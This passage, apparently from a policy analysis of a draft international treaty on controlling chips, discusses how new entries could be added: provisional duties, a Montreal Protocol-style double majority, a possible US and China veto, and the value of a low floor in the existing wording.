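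States would have to accept that new duties could apply to them for six months before they had voted. The Montreal Protocol's double majority would give them some protection at the vote, since neither developed nor developing countries could impose a permanent entry on the other group. The United States and China might still insist on a veto, as in the draft treaty. A low floor would then matter more, because a veto can block a new entry but can't remove a chip the existing wording already covers.
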